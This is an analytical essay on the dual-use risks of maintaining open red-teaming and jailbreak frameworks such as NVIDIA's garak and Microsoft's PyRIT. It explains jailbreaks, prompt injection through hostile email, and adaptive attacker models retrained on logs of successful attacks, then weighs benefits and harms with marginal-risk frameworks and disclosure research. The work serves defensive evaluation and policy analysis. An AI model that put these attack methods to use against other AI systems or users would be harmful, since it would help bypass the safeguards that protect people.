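# Dual-use concerns in maintaining open AI red-teaming and jailbreak tools

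## What open red-teaming tools do and what it means to maintain them

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The practice started in the military and spread to computer security, and AI developers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person can do this by hand, typing attacks into a chatbot. A red-teaming framework is software that sends the attacks automatically and records which ones succeed. Two of the best known are garak, from the chip maker NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from Microsoft. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper that presents a competing tool from the company Dreadnode, lists both among the most widely adopted, along with Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval. garak and PyRIT are free and open source, so anyone can download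 them, read the attacks they contain and run them.

A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, a user might get a polite chatbot to write insults by putting the request inside a story. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI application follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The attacker need not take part in the conversation, and the user is often the victim. For example, an assistant that summarises email reads every message that arrives, and one of those messages can contain an attacker's instructions meant for the assistant rather than the person.

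People in the field use these terms more loosely. In the paper that introduced NVIDIA's tool *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) list a well-known family of jailbreaks under prompt injection. They also point out that an attack requires a rule to break, so if a developer has set no policy for a model, getting ugly text out of it "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue".

Something is dual use when the same features can serve both protection and harm. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), which studies a method for finding failures in AI agents, describes such methods as dual use because they support evaluation and repair, but the part that generates attacks can also be misused. How much this matters for a given tool depends on its marginal uplift, which is what the tool lets someone do that they couldn't have done without it. Copying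 a list of jailbreaks that already circulates on forums into a software repository gives little uplift, but a program that lets a beginner run the list against any model may give more.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project's introduction for users, compares garak with nmap, a network scanner, and with Metasploit, a collection of exploit code (programs that take advantage of specific flaws in conventional software). Garak works in a similar way, but it and PyRIT attack AI models and the applications around them. AI-driven penetration-testing tools, such as HexStrike AI and Strix, instead use an AI model to attack computer systems, so a report that criminals used one of them is not evidence about garak or PyRIT.

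### One test in garak

Language models that write code sometimes tell the programmer to install a package (a ready-made software component) that does not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. garak tests for this by asking the model for ordinary code, so the test needs no harmful content.

The test starts with a generator, garak's term for the connection to the model. A generator can connect to anything that takes in text and returns text, including a commercial model over the internet, a model on the user's own machine, a whole application behind a web address, or a few lines of Python. The probe then supplies the prompts, in this case requests for code, and specifies which detector to use. garak sends each prompt ten times by default because a model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time.

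The user can insert a buff, which alters the prompt, between the probe and the generator. Buffs can put the text in lower case, paraphrase it, translate it into another language and back, or write it in a different encoding. In this test, a paraphrase would help show whether the model invents packages only in response to one wording.

The detector then judges the replies. For this test, it looks up each package in PyPI, the public index of Python software, and counts any missing name as a failure. Other detectors search for telltale phrases or use a classifier, a small model trained to recognise something such as toxic language. Detection is the weakest step. Derczynski and colleagues call recognising failures automatically a severely challenging open problem, and concede that phrase matching catches only the one known issue it was written for.

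The last step is the report. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the detector judges to have produced the forbidden behaviour. If a test produces 840 replies and 798 pass, the other 42 are failures and the rate is 5%. A poor detector will give a wrong rate, however careful the rest of the run. garak writes a full record of every prompt, reply and verdict, a readable summary page, and a separate "hit log" that lists only the successful attacks.

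Even this harmless test is dual use, because the hit log would contain the names that the model invents. A developer needs those names to block them, and an attacker would want to register them.

### The same steps in PyRIT

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) on 22 February 2024. The company had been red teaming AI since 2019 and already had an open tool, Counterfit, for older kinds of machine learning. It built PyRIT for generative models. By October, when the paper *PyRIT* (2024) came out, Microsoft's AI Red Team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations, including work on the Copilot assistants and the Phi-3 models.

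The paper divides the software into six parts, and most of them have a counterpart in garak.

| Step | garak | PyRIT in 2024 | PyRIT in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system under test | generator | target | target |
| Supply the prompts | probe | dataset | dataset |
| Alter the prompts | buff | converter | converter |
| Carry out the attack | probe and harness | orchestrator | attack |
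| Judge the replies | detector | scorer | scorer |
| Keep the record | report and hit log | memory | memory |

PyRIT no longer has an orchestrator. Microsoft still used the word throughout its documentation in January 2025. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the change notes for PyRIT, the maintainers replaced the orchestrator in version 0.10.0, when they rewrote large parts of the package. By May 2026 the documentation used the term "attacks". Version 1.0.0 changed more names. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, a consultancy's review of the tool, "strategies" became "techniques", and scripts from before that version need rewriting.

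Some of the pairs in the table are only approximate. A garak probe contains both the prompts and the method for sending them, whereas PyRIT separates the two so that one dataset can be used in many attacks. PyRIT's memory is also more than a log, because an attack that runs over several turns has to look up its earlier messages. A PyRIT target need not be a model. To test for prompt injection, PyRIT can place text in a storage account and then have a second target read it, much as the e-mail assistant reads its inbox. garak can also test for indirect prompt injection, but Derczynski and colleagues leave out flaws in the wider system, such as insufficient access controls.

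PyRIT now has a scanner for routine use. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, the user picks a "scenario", which packages attack strategies, datasets and scoring, and runs it against a target. The 2026 paper on Dreadnode's tool still places PyRIT and garak among tools that an operator has to configure and run, unlike an agent that takes its goals in plain language. So the scanner has reduced the skill needed to use PyRIT, but some is still necessary.

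### Harness and attack modules

In this discussion of misuse, "harness" means all the parts of a framework that connect to models, run tests, score replies and write reports, but not the attacks themselves. The garak code uses the word more narrowly, only for the component that brings probes and detectors together. An attack module is a component that carries one attack technique or set of attack prompts. In garak, this is the probe. In PyRIT, a dataset, a converter and an attack can each carry part of a technique.

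A red-teaming tool's machinery can be separated from its attacks. NVIDIA's instructions for writing garak extensions describe a blank probe, which sends an empty prompt, and a test generator, which returns an empty answer. Developers can use these to run the machinery from end to end without attacking anything. Attack modules can also be distributed separately. 0DIN's *Probes* offers packs of jailbreaks as add-ons for garak.

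Most of the misuse concern is about the attack modules, because the harness is ordinary test software. The harness produces statistics, such as confidence intervals over 840 replies, which are of little use to someone who wants a single forbidden answer from a chatbot. How long an attack module stays useful to that person depends on whether its attack is static or adaptive.

A static attack replays fixed prompts, as many of garak's probes do. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that fixed prompts cover only a small part of what someone could type and go stale because developers can train their models on any public prompt. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies. In garak's example, atkgen, a small attacking model converses with the target and tries to steer it towards toxic language. Derczynski and colleagues tried it on seven models and found toxic replies at rates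 from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. The attack had modest success against the stronger models, but the attacker was GPT-2, a model from 2019. garak can also use its own output to create new attacks by retraining this attacker on the hit log, which records successful attacks from earlier runs.

PyRIT relies much more on adaptive attacks. The 2024 paper describes attacks ranging from sending an altered prompt to having half a dozen models write an attack together and refine it over several turns.

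A static module is in effect a published list of attacks, which defenders can read too. It probably helps an attacker most on the day it appears and less with every model update. An adaptive module contains a procedure, which stays useful longer. A user can get a stronger attack by connecting the module to a stronger attacking model, without changing the code.

This is also why the harness is not wholly neutral. PyRIT uses the same kind of component to connect to the system under test and to the model that writes the attacks, so a new connection can add either a system to attack or a model to write attacks. Scorers measure results, but Microsoft's documentation also describes the scorer as the part that gives feedback to the attack. In a static test, a better scorer only makes the results more accurate, but in an adaptive test it also gives the attacking model more reliable feedback for choosing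 its next attempt.

### What maintenance consists of

Maintaining these tools means continuing to work on them after release, which involves several different jobs. Examples appear in PyRIT's change notes, NVIDIA's (2025) notes for garak 0.12.0, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests*, and a review of garak by AppSec Santa, a site that compares security tools.

| Job | Example | Does it change what the tool can attack? |
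|---|---|---|
| Fixes and upkeep | A crash in garak when it used the connection to Microsoft's Azure service | No. It restores what the tool could already do |
| New model connections | A PyRIT target for video models such as Sora | Yes. Old techniques reach new systems |
| New attack modules | Audio probes in garak 0.12.0 | Yes. The tool gains a technique or new prompts |
| Better scoring and reports | Confidence intervals for attack success rates in garak 0.14.1 | Not for static attacks. A better scorer can strengthen adaptive ones |
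| Review of contributions | A decision on whether to accept an outsider's jailbreak template | Indirectly. Reviewers control which modules get in |

Upkeep takes a lot of maintainers' time because model providers change their interfaces and the libraries underneath the tools change too. In *BlackIce*, Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025), at the data company Databricks, found that red-teaming tools often need conflicting versions of the same software. They packed 14 tools into one container and froze every version. That works for a while, but a frozen connection fails once the service it connects to changes.

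PyRIT's release notes for version 0.9.0 list 37 changes, five of which add attack material: two new converters, an extension of an existing one, a set of scenarios about persuasion and deception, and a dataset of multilingual prompts. Most of the other 32 concern scorers, documentation, installation, tests and fixes. One release is a small sample, and version 0.10.0 added far more datasets and converters. A count of changes also doesn't measure danger, since one strong adaptive attack could be more dangerous than a hundred text encodings. Still, someone who funds a year of PyRIT's maintenance is largely funding work that gives attackers no new technique.

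Four of those five additions came from first-time contributors to PyRIT, so the review of contributions matters. The maintainers also invite such work. In the documentation, they mention hundreds of attacks in research papers and ask readers to turn them into modules. garak grew in a similar way. Derczynski and colleagues incorporated published jailbreak research into the tool, and they note that the original research code usually needs significant modification before it will run in a general setting. The techniques in these modules were often already public, but the tools give non-experts working versions they can use against many models.

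The labels in the change notes are a poor guide to what a change does. The notes for version 0.9.0 list the removal of "harm-specific prevention" from Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, as a fix. Judging by its name, that change alters how the attack behaves rather than repairing something like a broken connection. In garak 0.12.0, a single change added both a connection to an audio model and the audio probes to use on it. A funder who wants to support the harness but not the attacks would have to read each change.

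### Where the two projects stand

garak began as the work of Leon Derczynski, whose copyright notice dates from 2023. In 2024 the code still sat under his personal account on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code; it has since moved to NVIDIA's. The licence is Apache 2.0, and in June 2026 the package index listed version 0.15.0. AppSec Santa counted 71 contributors around the release of version 0.14.0 in February 2026, and Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*, a page that tracks the project's popularity, later gave 99.

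Microsoft owns PyRIT and releases it under the MIT licence. Rubinlake reports that version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 on 4 September, and the package page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*, now lists 1.2.1. Cankurt's *PyRIT* listed 117 contributors in February 2026. Rubinlake reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September, but this is a poor measure of the number of users because automated test systems often download a package again for every run.

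Both licences let anyone copy, change and share the code. Rubinlake counted about 900 copies of PyRIT's repository made by GitHub users. If Microsoft or NVIDIA stopped work, every released attack module would stay available, and anyone could continue developing the last version.

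## The argument: what continued maintenance adds for each side

### What the makers claim

The garak and PyRIT teams have published their reasons for releasing attack software. Derczynski and colleagues accept that releasing garak may at first let malicious users attack models more successfully. They expect a net gain in safety once people report the weaknesses they find, citing research on how companies handle reports of flaws in conventional software. They add that published exploits have driven research into mitigations for conventional software, and that AI applications still lack such research.

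This is right only if people who find weaknesses report them to someone who can act on them. garak leaves that step to the user. It keeps the results on the user's machine, with an option to upload them to the AI Vulnerability Database, a non-profit public archive. The report then has to lead to a fix, and the fix has to reach the systems people use before attackers have done more damage than it prevents. garak must also make some of this happen that otherwise wouldn't. It adds nothing to the defence if the developer would have found the same weakness that month by typing prompts into its own chatbot.

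In *PyRIT*, Microsoft's researchers write that the toolkit's ready-made attacks lower "the barrier to entry", so that security researchers can test their own models. But the attacks lower it for anyone who installs the package. This justifies publishing the tool only if the useful tests it makes possible outweigh the harmful attacks, which depends on who couldn't have run them without it.

garak's makers have an answer to that. On the project's home page, garak's *LLM vulnerability scanner*, they give their aim as lifting the "security poverty line", a term for the level below which an organisation can't afford to protect itself properly. A large AI company can build its own testing software. A small firm with one chatbot and no security staff probably can't, so a free tool changes what it does. This is a better argument than a general appeal to openness because it picks out who benefits.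 Unfortunately, the same reasoning picks out the attackers who benefit, who are also the ones that couldn't have built the tool themselves.

Research papers from 2026 discuss dual-use concerns in a few sentences. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) describe a small language model trained at NVIDIA to write attacks for any goal a user describes in plain language. They acknowledge the dual-use risk and say they believe access to such tools helps developers "on balance", but they measure neither the benefits nor the risks. They also leave for future work whether developers can use the attacks to train more resistant models, which is one of the main ways such tools would help developers.

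*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* makes no claim about the balance. It publishes only aggregate results and recommends releasing the code in a form consistent with responsible disclosure. In conventional security, that means coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the affected developer about a flaw and allow time for a fix before publishing. The recommendation is more cautious than NVIDIA's statement, but it's unclear what it would require for a method that works on models from several companies, with no single flaw to fix or developer to tell.

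### When publication favours the attacker

When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, critics borrowed two arguments from computer security. They said that attackers would work out anything withheld anyway, and that defenders can't prepare for what they don't know about. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask what must be true of a field for those arguments to hold there.

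Publication adds little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other, or who can't use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code widens this zone to include people with almost no expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for attackers who run other people's programs.

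A red-teaming framework comes close to that case, though some modules come closer than others. One of garak's original probes is a collection of 666 jailbreaks from online communities, which adds little. But few hobbyists would have rebuilt the automated methods from research papers, and a working version may be what someone in the Goldilocks zone lacks.

Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution can spread easily. Flaws in conventional software tend to meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Landlords learned about it at the same time as burglars,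 but the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. That conclusion doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks. They mostly had in mind AI used against people, as when criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to get money over the telephone. No one can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, but a developer may be able to fix the model flaw that a jailbreak exploits. They also wrote before ChatGPT existed, so it makes more sense to apply their questions to jailbreaks than to rely on their conclusion.

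### Who can fix a jailbreak, and how fast

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can change the model for every user at once. Derczynski and colleagues note that developers update such models while they are running, sometimes from one day to the next. A report about one jailbreak can therefore lead to a quick fix that takes almost no effort to distribute, less than most software patches do.

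The developer can block a known prompt immediately, but the fix may stop only that prompt, and the developer can't keep people from finding others. Derczynski and colleagues describe aligning a model's output with what people want as an unsolved problem. They cite research suggesting that a standard training method can make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with adversarial prompts.

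Blocking known prompts works against static modules but gives limited protection against adaptive ones. The developer can also run an adaptive module, though, and collect thousands of failures to train against. Adaptive modules are more useful to both sides, and the side that puts more work into using them probably has the advantage.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer can't revoke the copies, doesn't normally see how people use them, and can't stop users from retraining them to remove the safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one.

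Jailbreaks for open-weight models may be among the least important for direct misuse, even though fixes do little good there. A person who can retrain the safeguards away doesn't need a jailbreak, and others may be able to download a version that somebody else has altered. One of the seven models in garak's own trial, for example, was "Wizard uncensored".

Prompt injection is different because the user is the victim. Suppose a small firm builds an e-mail assistant on an open-weight model. The firm wants to be safe, and it can install a newer model, filter incoming messages or limit what the assistant can do. But every such firm has to act separately, and many won't hear about the problem, which makes this much more like the locks than like a software patch. A published prompt-injection module could stay useful to attackers against these firms for years, but these firms also have the most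 to gain from running it before attackers do.

### The right comparison for another year of work

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found that six left out steps or covered them only partly.

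They also applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They found that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools such as Metasploit and defenders could use the same methods. They found considerable extra risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made these easy for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find. Openness alone therefore doesn't determine the added risk, and a red-teaming tool with many modules may need more than one assessment.

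Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines, and maintaining a tool calls for a different baseline from releasing it. The alternative to NVIDIA's first release of garak was having no garak at all, whereas the alternative to another year of maintenance is leaving the latest version online without updates. Every module released so far is available either way, so none counts for or against continuing maintenance. The six steps then apply only to what the year's work would add.

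| Step in the framework | Question about another year of maintenance |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse the new modules and connections, against which systems, and for what? |
| Existing risk | What can those people already do with the current version, other tools and jailbreaks from forums? |
| Existing defences | Which of the new attacks do developers already block? |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Do the new attacks succeed where the current version fails? |
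| Ease of defence | Can someone fix what the new modules expose, and will the fix reach the systems in use? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How much stronger will attacking models become, and will defenders keep running the tool? |

The last row matters because a module's current weakness is a poor reason to dismiss it. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge the family of methods that will grow out of a piece of work, rather than its first version. garak's 2024 attack-writing model was modest. Two years later, Padmakumar and colleagues used a much newer model, and training raised its success rate from about 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it was trained on.

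Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no way of weighing benefits against risks and leaves out what people lose when a developer decides not to publish. When the decision is whether to keep maintaining a tool, this loss depends on how quickly the tool would stop being useful if it were abandoned.

### How attacks and scores age

Derczynski and colleagues borrow the term "fragile prompts" from earlier research on people who attack language models. Each attack has a new goal or faces a new model. Developers also keep changing the models to resist attacks, so a prompt that works in March may fail in June.

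Whole collections of prompts also become outdated, which Derczynski and colleagues call dataset "rot". They compare it to what happened with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits for testing image recognition. Researchers tuned their systems to MNIST for so long that it represented the real task less and less. The same happens to public attack prompts as developers train against them. Scores keep rising while less and less of the collection resembles current attacks.

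garak's attack-writing model has the same weakness. It learned from red-teaming conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected, and other developers had used those conversations to teach their models what not to say. The targets had probably met such attacks before. Retraining on fresh results is the remedy, but someone has to do it.

The scores also go out of date because garak interprets them by comparison with a group of recent models. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but there is no normalised scale, and scores from different probes can't be compared. garak's *Calibration* explains that old models make the comparison too easy, but that changing the group often makes it hard to compare one run with another. If a chatbot passes 80% of a test, it looks good when the group averages 70%, but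 poor once newer models average 90%. Rubinlake's review of garak reports that the maintainers warn against relying on pass rates older than six months.

Defenders lose more than attackers when a tool goes out of date. When an old jailbreak fails, an attacker can see that and tries something else, but a tester counts the model's refusal as a pass. Rubinlake makes this point about garak's best-known jailbreaks, which developers have trained against so widely that passing the test overstates how well a model would resist new ones. Padmakumar and colleagues likewise warn that over-optimised static tests can give "a false sense of security". An abandoned scanner that still installs and runs could therefore be worse for a small firm than no scanner, unless it carries a clear notice of its age.

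However, old attacks lose their effect only against models that somebody updates. A firm that built its assistant on a 2024 open-weight model and hasn't changed it since is still just as exposed to 2024 attacks. Ending maintenance of the tools would therefore do very little to hinder attackers who look for neglected systems.

### Would ending maintenance disarm only defenders?

Supporters of continued maintenance can argue that stopping work would hurt only defenders, because attackers will fork the code, making a copy they can develop separately. The licences allow this, and people have already forked both projects many times. Rubinlake gives about 1,300 forks for garak alone. That count doesn't show that anyone would maintain a fork, because people also make one just to propose a small change.

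The argument also treats attackers as a single capable group. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all wrongdoers by the most capable among them. A skilled criminal group could maintain a fork, but it could also write its own attacks, so it gained little from the official tool. The attackers who gain most from maintenance can run the software but can't repair it. When a model provider changes its interface, their copy stops working, and they would need someone more skilled to publish a working fork. One such person could supply thousands of others, so it isn't safe to assume that this won't happen. But the licence only permits a fork and doesn't show that anyone would publish one.

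Defenders can fork the code too. Microsoft's AI Red Team would surely keep a private version of PyRIT if the public project closed, and other large developers could do the same. Small firms below the security poverty line would lose the tool. So ending maintenance would take it away from unskilled attackers and defenders, while skilled ones would keep it.

Honest volunteers might also take over the project, in which case neither side loses the tools and a funder who withdraws changes very little. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of reasoning for researchers. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will publish the same thing, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That rule is sensible for setting norms, because otherwise everyone could excuse publishing by saying that someone else would do it. It seems less suitable for a funder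 choosing between projects, who needs to know what the money will change. If other people would do the same work anyway, the grant does less good and less harm.

The forking argument is strong for published code and simple repairs but weak for new attack modules, because nobody can copy a module that doesn't exist yet. If maintenance stops, the existing attacks stay public, but this year's research no longer becomes working modules unless someone else adapts it.

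A better argument is that both sides lose when a project closes, but testers lose more. Kapoor and colleagues observe that an attacker looking for software flaws needs only one that works, whereas a defender has to deal with all of them. If the same holds for AI models, one skilled person with a good adaptive attack could serve many attackers well enough. Testers need broad and current coverage, which takes a team to maintain. The weakness of this argument is that broad coverage also helps an attacker, who can run everything in the library until something works.

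### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

**Yearly net value = (testers × share who would not otherwise test × share of tests leading to a fix × loss averted per fix) − (attackers × added successes per attacker × harm per success) − upkeep**

All the numbers here are invented to show how the parts interact. Suppose 2,000 organisations each use the tool to test a system once this year, and 20% of them would not have tested without the year's maintenance. Maintenance then adds 400 tests. If 10% of those tests lead to a fix, and each of the 40 fixes averts a loss of $20,000, the benefit is $800,000.

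Now suppose 300 people misuse the tool, and the year's maintenance gives each of them an average of 0.5 more successful attacks than the old version would have. At $2,000 each, those 150 extra successes cause $300,000 in harm. Upkeep costs another $300,000. The net value is $800,000 − $300,000 − $300,000, or $200,000 in favour of maintenance.

The table gives the point at which each input would turn the result negative if the others stayed the same.

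| Input | Invented value | Net value is negative if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 2,000 | below 1,500 |
| Share who would not otherwise test | 20% | below 15% |
| Share of tests leading to a fix | 10% | below 7.5% |
| Loss averted per fix | $20,000 | below $15,000 |
| Attackers | 300 | above 500 |
| Added successes per attacker | 0.5 | above about 0.83 |
| Harm per success | $2,000 | above about $3,333 |
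| Upkeep | $300,000 | above $500,000 |

With these numbers, the net benefit becomes a loss if any one of the four benefit inputs falls by more than a quarter, or if any one of the three harm inputs rises by more than two thirds. Smaller errors can combine to have the same effect. If the share who would not otherwise test and the share of tests leading to a fix are each 15% lower than assumed, the benefit drops to $578,000 and the result is a loss of $22,000. Nobody knows the real values to within 15%, so a confident claim that a tool is good or bad "on balance" needs a wider gap between benefit and harm than this one.

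Researchers can at least try to measure marginal uplift, the number of added successes per attacker, through experiments. Harm per success is harder to measure because an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that 149 of the 150 extra successes still cost $2,000 each, but one costs $1 million. The harm rises to $1,298,000 and the net value falls to −$798,000. Such a case is unlikely for a module that gets chatbots to swear, but it could determine the result of the whole calculation for one aimed at assistants that can move money.

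The formula understates the benefit of maintenance in some ways and overstates it in others. It omits the value of newer attacks to organisations that would have tested anyway with older ones, and the value of avoiding false reassurance from an outdated scanner. It also assumes that fixes increase in proportion to testers, but ten testers who find the same weakness in the same model produce one fix, while ten attackers with the same jailbreak can each do separate harm. However, a single fix to a popular hosted model may protect millions of people, so the loss averted can vary as widely as the harm.

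The formula also values the tool as a whole, but maintainers can choose which modules to include. Suppose one module accounts for $200,000 of the $300,000 harm but only $50,000 of the benefit. Dropping it would raise the net value from $200,000 to $350,000, even if upkeep stayed the same. But this only works if maintainers drop the module before release, because attackers can keep a copy once it is out.

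## What the record of public attack tools in conventional security shows

People have published working attacks on ordinary software for decades, and Metasploit has packaged them for anyone to use since 2003. If public attack tools tend to make systems safer, as the garak team expects, that history should show it. Derczynski and colleagues support this expectation by citing a 2021 review by Ahmed, Deokar and Lee, which synthesises research on vulnerability disclosure, the ways people who find a flaw make it known. These include selling the information to a buyer and disclosing it without a sale.

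The review is relevant to garak's condition that users report the weaknesses they find. It gives weaker support to claims about distributing attacks, because a finder can disclose a flaw in full without giving anyone a program that exploits it, and garak and PyRIT supply such programs. Disclosure studies are still worth starting with because they have the best data. The evidence on exploit code and complete attack tools is more relevant to garak and PyRIT, but there is less of it.

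### Disclosure speeds up attackers and defenders

Much of the data comes from intrusion detection systems, which watch the traffic entering a company's network and raise an alert when it matches a signature, a pattern typical of an attack on a particular flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used these alerts to compare flaws that the finder revealed to everyone at once, which security researchers call full disclosure, with flaws that the finder first reported privately to the software maker or a security organisation.

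Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, though the total number of attacks stayed about the same. It also raised the risk that a firm would suffer its first attack. The effect was stronger in periods when many other flaws became public, perhaps because attackers deliberately strike when security staff are busy.

In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham report from 2.4 billion alerts at 960 firms that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner but also ended sooner. They infer that defenders put countermeasures in place earlier and that attackers moved on once the attacks stopped working, so they do not conclude that private disclosure is better. An earlier paper, Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, reports a slight decrease in total attacks, whereas the later study found no change.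 Both papers found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure, so that result looks firmer than either finding on volume.

The alerts count attempted attacks, so they can't show whether full disclosure increases or reduces harm. An attempt in the first week is more likely to reach an unprotected system than one six months later, so full disclosure could cause more damage with the same number of attacks. It could also cause less, if faster patching protects enough firms that would otherwise have stayed exposed for months.

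There is more direct evidence that disclosure makes software companies act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* combined records from two organisations that publish flaws, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) and SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure raised the probability that a company would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Companies reacted faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, so who publishes a flaw also seems to matter.

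Attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying what its patch changes. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006) found that when a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks, although they rose slowly again later. Even a purely defensive release can therefore show attackers where to look, which complicates the choice between publishing and secrecy.

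### Giving some defenders a head start

Some companies buy information about software flaws from the people who find them. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) studies a scheme in which the buyer shares this information with its own subscribers, and the software maker may get time to write a patch. This is the closest conventional parallel to staged release, in which the maker of a red-teaming framework gives some users access to attack modules before, or instead of, publishing them.

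Only 345 of the 13,249 flaws published in 2006 and 2007 came through iDefense or the Zero Day Initiative, the two markets then operating. Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws for which Ransbotham and colleagues had full data, including alerts. The estimates below adjust for recorded differences between flaws, such as type, complexity and impact.

| Outcome | Flaws from a market, compared with others | Statistical evidence |
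|---|---|---|
| Rate of exploitation over the whole study | 27% lower | Too imprecise to distinguish from no effect |
| Rate of exploitation in the first month | 55% lower | Weak (p < 0.10) |
| Rate of exploitation in the first week | 73% lower | Weak (p < 0.10) |
| Number of alerts | About 28% lower | Strong (p < 0.01) |

Attackers exploited only 39 flaws within the first week, and few flaws of any kind came through a market, so the first-week figure, though large, is uncertain. The two groups also differed from the start. Flaws in how software handles input were less likely to reach a market, and attackers exploited them more often. The calculation corrects for this difference, but not for characteristics that nobody recorded. Still, the results don't support the fear that the markets would leak enough information to make exploitation more likely.

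Ransbotham and colleagues also found that if an intrusion detection signature existed on the day a flaw became public, the rate of exploitation was about 2.4 times as high over the whole study and 5.7 times as high in the first week. They take this as some evidence that attackers learn how to exploit a flaw by studying its signature. The difference could also arise because the people who write signatures probably start with the flaws they expect attackers to use, and because a detection system that already has a signature will notice the first attack sooner.

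### Exploit code and later attacks

Published exploit code helps attackers more than disclosure alone because it spares them the work of turning a description into an attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for only 3,164 of the 75,807 catalogued flaws they examined, or about 4%. Half of that code appeared within two days of the starting date they used, but the average was 91 days because some of it appeared very late.

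More recent figures are similar. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which examines whether AI models that search for software flaws help defenders, compared groups of flaws and found that between 2% and 5% had public exploit code by late October 2026. The study calls public exploit code and actual exploitation "only loosely linked". Attackers leave much of the code that researchers publish unused, and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

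That count includes both demonstrations on GitHub and modules in Metasploit, a widely used testing tool. A rough demonstration may work on only one version of a program, and a beginner may not manage to run it. A Metasploit module comes with a common interface and fits into a larger set of attacks. So a count of all public exploit code doesn't measure how much this packaging adds, which is much of what garak and PyRIT provide.

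Security teams nevertheless treat exploit code as a warning. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues presented the best-known forecast of attacks in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019). They built it to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure, so that companies with too many flaws to fix can start with the likeliest targets. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the current system estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs include whether exploit code is public, the flaw's age, the software's maker and online discussion of the flaw.

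Public exploit code can predict attacks without causing them. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports that people write more of this code for flaws that are easy to exploit, do serious damage, have attracted earlier research and follow a familiar pattern. Public code existed for 43.8% of code-injection flaws, which let attackers run their own commands, but for only 10.3% of flaws that make a program read data outside the intended area of memory. Attackers have good reasons to prefer code-injection flaws whether or not anyone publishes code for them.

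An invented example shows how large a false effect this can produce. Suppose that, of 1,000 flaws, 100 are easy to exploit and 900 are hard. Attackers use half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, whether or not exploit code has been published. Researchers publish code for 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones.

| | Flaws with public code | Flaws without public code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws attacked | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
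| Hard flaws attacked | 2 of 40 | 43 of 860 |
| All flaws attacked | 32 of 100 (32%) | 63 of 900 (7%) |

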